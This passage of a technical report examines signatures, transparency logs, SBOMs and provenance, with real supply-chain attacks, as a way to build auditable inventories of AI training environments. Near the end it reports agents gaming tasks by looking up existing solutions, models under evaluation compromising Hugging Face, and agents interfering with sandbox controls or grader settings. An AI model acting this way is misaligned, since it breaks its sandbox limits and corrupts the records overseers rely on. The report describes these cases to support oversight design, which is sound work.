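Sigstore, an open-source project, largely removes this chore. To sign a file, a developer logs in with an existing account, and the signing software creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The software signs the file, records the signature in a public log called Rekor and deletes the private key. A verifier checks the signature, the account named in the certificate, and a trusted timestamp showing that the file was signed while the certificate was valid.

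An automated build service can sign in the same way under its own identity. This method makes a stolen key nearly useless, but an attacker who takes over the account can still sign as its owner. The unexpected signature would appear in the log, where the owner might notice it.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a list that anyone with access can check for changes to its past. Rekor and similar logs do this with a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into a single digest. For a log of eight entries, the tree looks like this:

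```
                  root
              /          \
        h1234              h5678
       /     \            /     \
    h12       h34      h56       h78
   /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
  h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row contains the digest of each entry. The log's software joins h1 and h2 and hashes the result to get h12. It continues upward in the same way until one digest remains, called the root. If anyone changes entry 3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. The log's operator signs the root and publishes it.

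Suppose entry 3 is the digest of an environment inventory. The company can prove to an inspector that the entry is in the log by supplying just h4, h12 and h5678. The inspector does the rest:

1. Hash the entry to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

This is an *inclusion proof*. The inspector doesn't need to see the other entries. The proof stays short as the log grows, because each doubling adds only one digest. For a log with about a million entries, the proof contains 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

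A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. If the inspector saved the root when the log had four entries, that root was h1234. Once the log has eight entries, the operator supplies h5678, and the inspector checks that combining the two gives the new root. If the operator had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, the old root would no longer be part of the new tree.

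These proofs make it hard to backdate a record. Suppose a company finishes a training run in March and learns in September that an inspection is coming. It can add a more flattering inventory to the log then, but it can't insert it among the March entries without contradicting the March root. This protection depends on someone outside the company having a copy of that root. Otherwise, a company running a private log could build a new tree. SLSA therefore recommends a third-party log, separate from the places that host the code and the packages.

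A dishonest operator could also maintain two versions of the log and show one to an American inspector and the other to a European one. Each version would pass its own inclusion and consistency proofs. The inspectors could detect this by comparing roots, since two different lists of the same length would have different roots. They could also insist on roots countersigned by independent witnesses, who each check that entries have only been added to the log since they last signed. The Go programming language already has a related protection, a shared database of digests that ensures everyone who downloads a particular version of a package gets the same file.

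Like a signature, a log doesn't establish whether an entry is true. A company could omit an environment from its inventory, log the inventory's digest and later produce a valid inclusion proof.

If the log contains only digests, as it probably would to protect trade secrets, a company could log ten different inventories for the same run and later reveal whichever one suited it. To prevent this, the rules would need to require exactly one entry for each run, filed under an identifier that the inspector can see. Any correction would have to be added as a new entry that refers to the old one. Even then, the inspector would need some other way to learn of a run that the company never logged.

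### Rebuilding instead of trusting the builder

Signatures and logs help a user decide whose claims about a build to trust, and reproducible builds reduce the need for that trust. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output. Another organization can then rebuild ShiftPlanner from its source code, hash the result and compare the digest with that of the published package. If the digests match, BuildCo added nothing to the package that the declared inputs wouldn't have produced.

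The comparison also helps check whether BuildCo's statement is complete, which a signature alone can't do. If the statement omits a library that changed the finished program, an organization that rebuilds the program without that library will get a different digest or no working program. A matching digest doesn't prove that BuildCo used nothing else, but it shows that anything left out wasn't needed to produce that output.

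SLSA calls a build "verified reproducible" only when two or more independent platforms have corroborated it. No SLSA level requires this corroboration, though a platform may use it to meet the requirements. The method works well with in-toto, whose thresholds let a user require matching signed results from several rebuilders. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe such an arrangement for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

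Rebuilding has limits. If ShiftPlanner's source code contains a malicious feature, every honest rebuilder will reproduce it. The rebuilders also need to be independent, because one vulnerability in software they all use could let an attacker compromise every copy. And many builds, even of conventional programs, don't give identical results without extra work, and repeating an AI training run is much harder.

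Rebuilding closed-source software also requires access to its code. The owner has to either show the code to several outside organizations, which according to SLSA is unacceptable in many cases, or set up several independent rebuilders of its own, which would probably cost too much. Rebuilders inside the company would also do little to reassure an inspector who distrusted the company as a whole.

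## The record in ordinary software: adoption, accuracy and attacks

Software makers have used SBOMs and signed provenance long enough for researchers to measure how well they work. Ordinary software should be an easier case than AI training environments, because most producers want their records to be right and anyone who has the finished program can look for components that the SBOM missed. Problems that appear in ordinary software would probably be worse in training environments.

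### Who makes and uses SBOMs

Surveys of companies give a more encouraging picture of SBOM adoption than studies of individual developers and projects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organizations were implementing SBOMs or planning to. That figure doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

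Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2023), in *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders*, invited more than 4,400 people to answer questionnaires and received 150 valid responses. They found many of them through SBOM-related projects and mailing lists, so the sample should lean toward people who know the subject, yet only 84 respondents were familiar with SBOMs. In one group of 22 who worked on especially critical open-source projects, such as programming languages and databases, nine were unfamiliar with SBOMs and another seven knew about them but hadn't adopted them. Stalnaker and colleagues also cite a study of C and C++ libraries that examined more than 24,000 GitHub repositories and found recognizable SBOMs in fewer than ten.

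These figures are several years old, and adoption has probably grown since. But the survey also suggests a reason for slow adoption that may still apply. Customers and governments press companies that sell finished products to provide SBOMs, while the people who write the libraries inside those products gain little from an SBOM. Companies therefore write entries for components they didn't make, and may miss something. An AI developer that used another company's training environments would be in the same position.

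The survey included 20 machine-learning practitioners. None knew of a bill-of-materials format for AI systems or datasets, but such formats had barely appeared by then. Seventeen thought a bill of materials for AI should describe the training data.

People who did use SBOMs often had complaints. In the largest group, a third of SBOM readers and 12% of SBOM producers mentioned poor quality as a problem. A lawyer whom Stalnaker and colleagues interviewed said that SBOMs rarely listed all direct and transitive dependencies and their origins.

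### Different tools, different lists

Developers normally create an SBOM with a generator, a program that scans a project and writes the file. If generators worked well, two of them would list nearly the same components for the same project.

Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM generators on 3,287 GitHub projects written in C or C++, Java and Python. On average, the package lists from two generators overlapped by only 8% for C and C++, 10% for Python and 13% for Java. A year later, the researchers repeated the experiment with newer versions of all six tools and found no significant improvement. The package lists from the old and new versions of the same tool overlapped by only about half on average.

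The averages somewhat exaggerate the problem because they include ScanCode, which in a separate test on 100 Python projects listed only the project itself or ScanCode's own details. Some pairs did much better, but even the highest agreement, between Syft and cdxgen on Java projects, was only 64%.

Two tools can also agree and both be wrong, so Wang and colleagues compiled a reference list of dependencies for the 100 Python projects. The best generator, gh-sbom, found 58.5% of the listed packages, and about a quarter of the packages it reported weren't on the list. These figures cover only the 36 projects for which it produced a usable SBOM. Syft found 12% of the listed packages. Some of the extra packages may have been real transitive dependencies that the list left out, but the tools should still have found the listed ones, which were fairly obvious dependencies.

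Most surprisingly, different generators in a few cases gave different digests for what seemed to be the same file, even though they used the same hash function. Wang and colleagues blame unclear rules about how to identify a file and reproduce its digest. An environment inventory would depend heavily on digests, so its rules would need to specify exactly which bytes to hash. Otherwise an inspector could not tell a changed grader from an unchanged one hashed differently.

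### Why the lists differ

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the causes of such disagreements. They chose projects for which they could create a *lockfile*, a file in which a package manager records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency it has selected. This gave them a reliable list to compare against. They then ran three generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects, with the lockfiles available, and measured the average share of listed packages that each generator reported:

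| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The low JavaScript scores come mainly from *development dependencies*, packages that developers need to build or test a program but that aren't part of the finished product. Trivy leaves these out by default, though a bug causes it to include some. Syft leaves them out for projects that use npm but includes them for projects that use two other package managers.

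Leaving testing libraries and development tools out of a software bill of materials is defensible. A hospital that wants to know whether its scheduling program is vulnerable may not care which library the developers used for testing. But attackers have targeted development tools, so a company's security team would want them listed. Prado and colleagues found that SPDX and CycloneDX explain in detail how to represent a dependency but don't precisely define which dependencies to include.

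Training environments, like development dependencies, are used to build a product but are not part of it, so an SBOM generator designed to describe finished software could omit all of them and still be working as intended.

Prado and colleagues then deleted the lockfiles and ran the generators again. Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. On the Rust projects, cdxgen's coverage fell to 3.2% because it read only the developers' short list of requested packages, not the full set that the package manager would have selected. The projects hadn't changed, but the generators no longer had the package manager's record of the components it chose. This is strong evidence for letting the training software write the environment inventory during the run.

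Even a good generator can have unexpected gaps. The version of cdxgen in the study skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples", and the resulting SBOM had no indication of the omission. Neither Syft nor Trivy recorded component digests, although the 2026 minimum elements include them.

Container images are often used as sandboxes for AI models. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) reports that many popular images contain manually installed software that common SBOM generators overlook. It also cites a comparison in which nine scanning tools found between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in a single application. The counts differed partly because the tools used different vulnerability databases.

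Attackers may also be able to exploit the disagreements. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which generators were vulnerable to "parser confusion". In this attack, the attacker writes a project file that the generator reads differently from the package manager, so the SBOM doesn't match what the package manager installs.

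### How many packages carry provenance

Provenance is less common than SBOMs appear to be, though estimates depend heavily on which packages researchers count. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of packages in four public registries that developers download from: npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python), Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby). Between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had an attestation, depending on the registry.

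*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports much higher figures for npm, with provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. However, its samples included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and most packages in a registry are updated less often. The two sets of results are compatible if active projects are much more likely to adopt provenance. Adoption isn't always permanent. Of 188 packages that had published a stable release with provenance or a similar attestation, 19 later published one without either.

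Provenance protects users only if somebody checks it, and much less is known about how often that happens. pnpm, a program for installing JavaScript packages, has an optional setting that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned this setting on. That is very few compared with the millions of repositories on GitHub, but the count leaves out private projects and people who check in other ways.

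Solarin and colleagues also examined whether outsiders could rebuild published packages from source. Their software tried to find the source code for a package, rebuild it with standard commands and compare the result with the published file. It ignored differences that don't affect the code, such as timestamps and documentation. Multiplying the share of packages that it could rebuild by the share of rebuilds that matched gives these overall success rates for packages without provenance:

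| Registry | Rebuilt | Matched, of those rebuilt | Matched, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | about 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | about 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | about 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | about 27% |

The study left out packages with no link to public source code, so the rates for whole registries would be lower.

Packages with provenance did considerably better, but provenance itself wasn't the main reason. When Solarin and colleagues hid the provenance and had their software find the source in other ways, it did almost as well on the same packages. Using the provenance raised the share of matches by at most 3.6 percentage points, and lowered it slightly for RubyGems. Developers who adopt provenance seem to already build their software in a more orderly way.

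The most common cause of a mismatch was a build tool or dependency whose exact version nobody had recorded. One package had been built with version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython and was rebuilt with version 3.2.6, which generated different code. Some provenance also pointed to the wrong version of the source, because an automated process had edited the files, saved them as a new version and published that, while the provenance recorded the version from before the edits. These errors were not deliberate, and a signed list made at the start of a training run could become wrong in the same way.

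### What the records did in real attacks

Attacks on software are a harsher test of these records. The table covers some of the best-known cases and several recent compromises of public packages. Log4Shell was an accidental flaw, not an attack on the software's makers, but it is the usual example of why companies need SBOMs.

| Incident | Who was responsible | Signature or provenance | Was it true? | What the records did or could have done |
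|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence | The company's own signature on an altered update | Yes, the update came from SolarWinds | An independent rebuild could have revealed the added code |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Developers who made an honest mistake, which attackers then exploited | Genuine releases of the Log4j library | Yes | An SBOM could have shown which products contained Log4j |
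| XZ Utils, 2024 | A maintainer known as Jia Tan | The maintainer's own signature | Yes | Comparing the release with the public source could have revealed an altered build script |
| Ultralytics, first two releases, 2024 | An attacker who tampered with the build | Valid attestations | Yes | Attestations helped investigators find the point of entry |
| Ultralytics, last two releases, 2024 | The same attacker, with an old access token | None | No statement to check | The missing attestations helped expose the releases |
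| axios, March 2026 | Someone with the lead maintainer's account | None on the malicious releases | No statement to check | A comparison with earlier releases would have raised an alarm |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A group called TeamPCP | Valid provenance | Yes | A provenance check would have passed; better isolation would have stopped the attack |
| Red Hat packages, June 2026 | Someone with an employee's GitHub account | Valid provenance, according to a news report | Apparently | A provenance check would probably have passed |

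### Missing provenance as a warning

Ultralytics, a Python project for computer vision, suffered two kinds of malicious release within days. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how the attacker first planted malicious code in a cache of files that the project's automated build reused. The build then published two malicious versions with valid attestations. Investigators could see from the attestations and a public transparency log that the releases had come through the project's normal process, so the malicious code had entered either through the source or during the build. This considerably narrowed the search.

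The attacker later published two more versions with an old access token that the project had never revoked. These stood out because they had no attestations and matched no activity in the project's source repository. But attestations didn't prevent either pair of releases. PyPI expected this kind of attack to become less effective once installation tools began to check for attestations.

Santos-Grueiro examined how well such a check would work. He reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, then applied pnpm's rule to them. The rule flagged 17 releases, from five incidents. One of the five was the attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript library. Its earlier releases had come from a "trusted publisher", an automated process that the project had registered with npm, but the malicious releases lacked evidence of coming from one.

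The rule missed the other seven incidents because those packages had never carried provenance, so its absence was not a warning sign. In a wider count of 1,654 compromised packages, only 17.5% had earlier evidence that the rule could use.

pnpm's rule ranks the type of evidence but doesn't check which project the evidence names. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the attackers could therefore have got 15 of the 17 releases it blocked past the rule by adding evidence, such as provenance from their own repository.

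With the rule turned on, pnpm also raised false alarms, refusing to install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. Fourteen of these failures came from a single release of the semver library that a maintainer had published by hand to fix a security flaw. The rule couldn't distinguish the fix from an attack, because both lacked the provenance that earlier releases had.

Waiting a day before installing anything new, a much simpler precaution, would have done better against these 41 releases. It would have kept out 36 of them, since registries usually removed the malware within hours. This approach doesn't require provenance, but it depends on other people finding the malware first and would delay security fixes.

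These results support making environment inventories compulsory if regulators want to use them. When records are optional, their absence usually has an innocent explanation. If every training run above a certain size required a signed inventory, any run an inspector found without one would already be a violation.

### Malicious releases with valid provenance

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 of its packages, all with valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how they did it:

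1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions, before anyone had approved it.
2. The code planted malicious files in a cache that the project also used for its official releases.
3. When the official release process next ran, it loaded the planted files. They read a temporary login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish and sign the malicious packages.

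Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the attack to TeamPCP and reports that the attackers published the packages in six minutes. According to an advisory on GitLab, the packages contained malware that stole credentials. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The intruders also got into the GitHub environment of Grafana Labs, a company further down the chain, but not its customers' production systems, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

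The malicious packages' provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and the service that ran it, but nothing in the provenance distinguished the packages from genuine ones. Users who checked it would have learned where the packages came from and might well have installed them with more confidence.

Some news reports said that the packages met SLSA's Build level 3. The SLSA project disputes this, because the build service didn't isolate builds from one another as that level requires, and says that proper isolation would have blocked the attack. This is a fair defense of the standard, but it also means that people who followed the subject closely misjudged what the signature guaranteed. The project also accepts a more general limit, which is that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted process, the provenance can accurately describe a build the developers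 never intended.

Evidence outside the provenance would have exposed the attack. Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure because the project's own tests had found a problem. An alert for packages published by a failed run could have caught the attack within minutes. An inspector of AI training would similarly want the platform's logs as well as the signed inventory, to look for inconsistent events.

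The news site AlgeriaTech reports that in June 2026 attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and published 96 malicious versions of the company's npm packages with valid provenance, as had happened with TanStack. Across npm, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through projects' own trusted publishers.

The older cases in the table show the same pattern with ordinary signatures. Intruders changed SolarWinds' network-management program while the company's build system was compiling it, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. In the XZ Utils attack, the person known as Jia Tan spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and was authorized to sign its releases. Part of the malicious code was hidden in a binary file, which PyPI notes is hard for people and tools to review.

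Rebuilding from source could in principle have exposed several of these attacks. An independent rebuild would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache or SolarWinds' infected build system, so its output would have differed from the published version. But a mismatch is a useful warning only if untampered packages normally match. Only about 27% of ordinary npm packages can be rebuilt and matched automatically, so most mismatches and failed rebuilds have nothing to do with an attack.

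All of these attackers had to steal an account, deceive a project's maintainers or break into a build system, none of which a dishonest AI developer would need to do.

### Government rules in the United States and the EU

Governments have reached different conclusions about whether to require such records. After the SolarWinds attack, a 2021 executive order aimed to make companies selling software to the US government provide SBOMs. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later required federal agencies to obtain a signed self-attestation from each supplier, stating that it followed certain secure development practices.

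OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05, calling the earlier processes "unproven and burdensome" and saying they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. As Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* explains, agencies must still keep inventories of their software and hardware, but each now sets its own policy. Agencies may continue to use the old form, and they may contractually require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request.

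SAFECode, an industry group for software security, disagreed that the requirement had been especially burdensome. It argued that suppliers only had to state that they followed the practices, and that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly have been following them already. SAFECode complained instead that the form covered too few practices. It also argued that a single statement had been valid across the whole government, whereas separate rules for each agency could take suppliers more time.

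SAFECode is persuasive about cost, at least for companies with established security programs, though small suppliers may have found the work harder. But it doesn't really answer the charge that the processes were unproven, since it offers no evidence that signing the form made suppliers' products safer.

The EU is moving in the opposite direction. The SBOM requirement in its Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect in December 2027, according to Prado and colleagues. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM, but regulators can request it. This arrangement would suit an environment inventory, because a developer would probably want to show it only to an inspector.

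The Act sets a low standard for completeness, because the SBOM need only cover top-level dependencies. Two honest manufacturers could still scan the same product with different generators and submit very different lists, and Prado and colleagues warn that the choice of tool could lead to unnoticed violations. The Act shows that lawmakers are willing to require SBOMs, but it will not show whether the requirement works until regulators have more experience of enforcing it, in 2028 at the earliest.

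### Which benefits have evidence behind them

OMB's word "unproven" is too strong for provenance. The Ultralytics case shows that attestations can help investigators trace an attack, and that a missing attestation can expose a malicious release. Santos-Grueiro's reconstructions suggest that automatic checks would also catch some attacks that use stolen credentials, but miss most of them. Wider protection for users is still mostly expected rather than demonstrated, because few packages carry provenance and few people are known to check it.

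The main promised benefit of SBOMs is a faster search for vulnerable components. When researchers disclosed Log4Shell in December 2021, companies around the world had to find out which of their products contained Log4j, and those with good SBOMs could have searched them for the name. In the survey by Stalnaker and colleagues, about 81% of the people who read SBOMs used them to track vulnerabilities. But nobody appears to have measured how much time this saves or how many attacks it prevents. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly users' own accounts.

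Even an incomplete SBOM can help with such a search. If a company's SBOMs list Log4j in three products, it can start repairing those three immediately. It is much riskier to conclude that a fourth product is safe because its SBOM doesn't list Log4j, since the generators in Wang and colleagues' Python test missed at least 40% of known dependencies. An inspector enforcing a tool-only rule would usually need to draw this riskier conclusion, that a component is absent because it isn't listed.

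## How developers build and store training environments today

If an environment is missing from an inventory, an inspector can conclude little from that unless the entries identify whole environments. If an entry's digest covers only a Python package, a developer could replace the sandbox image or the grading model without changing the entry. Developers' technical reports show how much of an environment they store as fixed files, which can have digests, and how much they fetch or adjust during training.

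### Version numbers, "latest" and digests

Many training frameworks keep environments in folders inside the training software, which Senghaas and colleagues say makes it harder to track versions. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) announced a public registry that handles environments separately from that software. Each environment in the registry is a package with its own version number, and its author can pin its dependencies to exact versions.

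The first two commands below come from Prime Intellect's guide *Install & Use Environment*, which uses a word game as its example. The third uses pip, the standard Python installer, which can check a digest.

```
prime env install will/wordle
prime env install will/wordle@0.1.3
pip install "<address of the package>#sha256=<digest>"
```

The first command installs whichever version is newest. If a developer runs it in March and an inspector runs it in June, they may get different environments without knowing it. The second installs release 0.1.3, which is much better but depends on the registry never putting different files under the same number. The third makes pip reject any file that doesn't match the digest. A developer who used either of the first two commands can still hash the downloaded file, and an inventory should contain that digest.

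Even then, the digest covers only the package. Pinning dependencies is optional, and the installer picks the version of any dependency the author leaves unpinned. The package may also rely on files stored elsewhere. For example, the software-engineering environments for INTELLECT-3 load their sandbox images from a separate registry, so the package's digest would cover those images only if the package listed each one by digest.

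An environment's settings can also affect how a model learns to behave. The INTELLECT-3 web-search environment has an optional penalty for repetitive searches, which the team set to zero. Another developer could turn the penalty on and train a model to search differently with the same tasks and tools. An inventory therefore needs to record the settings for each run as well as the package.

### DeepSeek's layered environments

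*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that provides sandboxes for training and evaluating DeepSeek's models. One unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to about 380,000 running at once. DeepSeek has several such units.

DSec can assemble a sandbox from three kinds of layer. A base image provides the operating system and programming languages. A workspace adds the code and dependencies for a task. Toolkits add shared software such as the DeepSeek Harness, which lets the model work as an agent. The layers appear in the sandbox as a single set of folders.

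The platform used this many stored pieces and 103 toolkits in one week of early 2026. A container shares its host's operating-system kernel, while a microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

| | Containers | MicroVMs |
|---|---|---|
| Base images | 11,266 | 2 |
| Workspaces | 102,171 | 53,590 |
| Snapshots | – | 4,889 |
| Total size | 82.8 TB | 50.9 TB |

DeepSeek adopted layers so that engineers updating a toolkit could rebuild one layer instead of every image that contains the toolkit. Published layers never change, and each has its own version, so an inventory could identify an environment's stored files by a short list of layer digests. The inventory would also have to record the order of the layers, because when two layers contain the same file, the sandbox uses the copy from the upper one.

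There are few enough pieces to hash them all. SHA-256 digests for the roughly 172,000 pieces would take up about 5.5 megabytes. A single processor core hashing one gigabyte per second would need about 37 hours for 134 terabytes, and one DSec unit has 30,000 cores.

DSec converts container images from the standard format to a compressed one, merges some neighboring layers and stores file names separately from file contents. These steps leave the files in the sandbox unchanged but change the stored bytes and therefore their digests, so an inventory's rules would have to specify the stage at which to hash the image.

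DSec also starts a sandbox before downloading its whole image, then fetches pieces as the sandbox needs them. In a sample of container images, sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of the data. A machine that checked one digest for the entire image would have to download all of it and lose this saving. With a Merkle tree, the structure behind transparency logs, the machine can check each piece against the tree's root as it arrives. Linux's dm-verity feature already does this for read-only disks. Huang and colleagues don't mention such a check in DSec.

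### Environments that agents build

DeepSeek needs more environments than people could practically make by hand, so AI agents build them. An agent installs software and edits files in a sandbox, then can call the function `pack_diff`, which saves the disk changes as a snapshot. Other jobs can later restore the snapshot as a new sandbox, so the environment needs no separate build process.

At DeepSeek, the agents that build environments use different accounts from the agents that later attempt the tasks. A cleaning step removes leftover build data so that reference answers don't end up in the snapshots. An internal platform then checks the quality of the environments and exports them in standard formats for training and evaluation.

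A snapshot can have a digest like any other file, but it holds only the changes from an earlier disk, so its inventory entry would need that disk's digest too. Developers usually build an image from a list of commands that a reviewer can read and run again, whereas a snapshot does not record the steps of the agent's session that produced it. If a reviewer found a strange file in the environment, the digest would establish that the file was there during training but not why. DeepSeek could record those steps by keeping the session's log and signing an in-toto link, with the starting disk as the material and the snapshot as the product.

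### How close DeepSeek's platform comes to an inventory

DeepSeek's researchers built the internal platform partly to track all their environments. The platform and the permanent, versioned layers together already provide much of what an environment inventory would. DeepSeek built the platform for practical reasons, without a request from an inspector.

The platform, as Huang and colleagues describe it, catalogs environments, but they don't report that it records which training run used which version of an environment, which an inspector would need to know. They also don't report that it stores digests or signatures.

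DeepSeek could create most of the lending record from requests for sandboxes. Each request specifies an image or environment, limits on computing resources, and rules for network access. All requests pass through one gateway, the only permitted route between the training machines and the sandboxes. The gateway stores no information about individual sandboxes, which makes it easy to add more copies of it. A permanent log would be a small extra component. At a kilobyte per request, 3 million requests a day would take up 3 gigabytes.

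Such a log would still have gaps. The same gateway serves evaluation and environment-building, so each entry would need a reliable label for its purpose. Some environments, such as one that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, don't need a sandbox, so the training software would have to record them.

### Labels that can move

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model on 2,699 coding tasks. Their system shows how a digest can cover less than it seems to.

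The training software chooses tasks from an index in which each row only points to a task folder. The folder holds the tests, the grading script and a settings file. In Du and colleagues' example, the settings limit the agent to 50 minutes, one processor core and about four gigabytes of memory. They also specify a sandbox image whose name ends in ":latest".

A digest of the index would therefore cover only a list of pointers. A digest of the task folder would cover the tests and the time limit, but not the code the model has to repair, because somebody could attach the label "latest" to a different image. Container registries let users request an image by digest, so the settings file could contain the image's digest and the index could contain the task folder's digest. A single digest of the index would then identify the exact versions of the index, the folder and the image.

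Du and colleagues use ready-made images where they can and load them piece by piece, much as DSec does. Otherwise, their system builds an image from a recipe with pinned dependencies. In their measurements, setup took a median of 36 seconds with a recipe and one second with a ready-made image. Building from a recipe is also riskier for an inventory because two builds may differ slightly even with pinned dependencies, so the entry should include the digest of the finished image.

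Du and colleagues also pack the software that the tests depend on into the image. Some graders had needed network access, so a correct solution could fail because of a problem with an outside server. Checking an answer took longer with the dependencies packed, a median of 3.8 seconds compared with 2.7 without, but they kept the practice because it makes rewards reproducible. Developers who want consistent rewards therefore already have a reason to replace network connections with stored files, which is encouraging for environment inventories.

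The same experiments give a strong reason to include the *harness*, the software that writes the model's prompts, provides its tools and carries out its commands. Du and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same tasks with three harnesses. During training, the model's average response grew from 43,500 tokens (word fragments) to 90,900 with OpenHands SDK, and from about 41,000 to 51,000 with Claude Code. They ran each setup only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, an inspector enforcing a tool-only rule would want to know about anything that affects how long a model learns to work by itself, and a list of tasks and graders would omit the harness.

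### What a digest of stored files leaves out

A careful developer could give every stored part of an environment a fixed digest. But *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that calculating rewards may depend on other models or external services, and that a model may also use external services while it works. For these parts, the developer would have to record what happened during training as well as which files it used.

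The INTELLECT-3 web-search environment sends the model's queries to Serper, a commercial search service, and lets the model open live web pages from the results. Those pages can change while the package's digest stays the same, so the developer would need to save each query, the time, and the text returned.

Much of this material already exists during training, because the trainer needs the text the model processed to calculate an update. LEGO-RL captures it when the harness calls the model. Storing it would take fairly little space. INTELLECT-3 used 4,096 rollouts per training step, each with at most 65,536 tokens. At four bytes per token, that is at most 1.1 gigabytes per step, or about a terabyte for a thousand steps. The developer could put a digest of each batch in the inventory and keep the text for inspection.

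Saved rollouts contain only the pages that the model opened, so a developer cannot use them to rerun the environment with a model that makes different choices. Training on a fixed archive of web pages would allow such reruns, but it would make the task less realistic.

DSec gives each sandbox a list of network services it may use. One sandbox might have access to Python packages but not JavaScript ones, and the training software can change the list as a task moves from one stage to the next. These permissions affect what the model learns. Huang and colleagues report that agents sometimes used network services to look for existing solutions instead of solving the task as intended. An inventory would need to record each version of the list and the stage at which it applied.

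The services themselves also change, for example when a package server adds new releases. DeepSeek runs its own copies of package servers, so it could freeze one for the length of a training run and hash its contents. A developer can't do this with a tool that runs on another company's computers. The developer could record the provider, the stated version, and every request and reply, but only the provider could supply a hash of the software.

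This may be a common problem, since Prime Intellect describes a wave of startups that sell environments exclusively to a few large AI labs. A lab can hash an environment that a startup delivers as files, but if the startup runs the environment on its own servers, the inventory would need a signed statement from the startup.

**Model-based graders.** The INTELLECT-3 mathematics environment uses a model, CompassVerifier-7B, to re-examine answers. A developer can hash the grader's weights, instructions and settings, but its verdicts may still vary. Senghaas and colleagues found that a model with identical weights could produce significantly different token probabilities in their training software and their text-generation software. The developer should therefore save each verdict too. If the grader belongs to another company, the developer may have only a model name, which the provider could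 later attach to a newer model. The saved verdicts are then the main evidence of how the grader behaved.

INTELLECT-3's training software sorts problems into easy, normal and hard pools according to how often the model solves them, and it can draw a different number from each pool at every step. The team also adjusted the mix of subjects during training. Suppose two developers use the same two environments, one with single-answer programming problems and the other with 200-turn software repairs. If the first developer takes 5% of its training tasks from the repair environment and the second takes 95%, their lists of digests would be identical, but the second developer's model would have had far more practice at working independently.

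To distinguish the two, an inventory needs a dated log of the tasks used for each update and any changes to an environment or its settings. INTELLECT-3 used 256 tasks per step, so the task digests for each step would take up only eight kilobytes.

Some influences on a run are too small to be worth recording. DSec runs game-playing agents that have a fixed time limit for each move, and in one test with a chess program, other work on the same machine made each step up to 45% slower. DeepSeek's scheduling changes reduced the slowdown to about 17%. A busy machine could therefore change the result of a game without any change to the environment's files. This would matter to someone trying to reproduce a run exactly, but hardly to an inspector who wants to know what kind of behavior the developer was rewarding.

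### Why an honest developer would want a protected log

All of these records are reliable only if nobody alters them, and AI models could do so as well as the people running the training. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating compromised Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. At DeepSeek, Huang and colleagues found agents trying to interfere with the software that controls their sandboxes.

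An agent that changed a grader's settings during training would change what the model learns. If the training software sent a digest of the settings to a transparency log at every step, staff could find the first step where the settings changed and discard later checkpoints. The log would have to be stored where the agents couldn't write to it, with a copy of its root on a separate system. This is especially relevant at DeepSeek, where agents build the environments and can receive permission to manage parts of the platform. The log would protect a developer from its own agents, but an inspector would still have to consider training that the developer deliberately didn't log.

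## A worked design: tying one training run to its environments

Digests, signed records and transparency logs could together tie a training run to the environments it used. The design below is our own illustration, and nobody has built or tested it. It uses existing standards where they fit.

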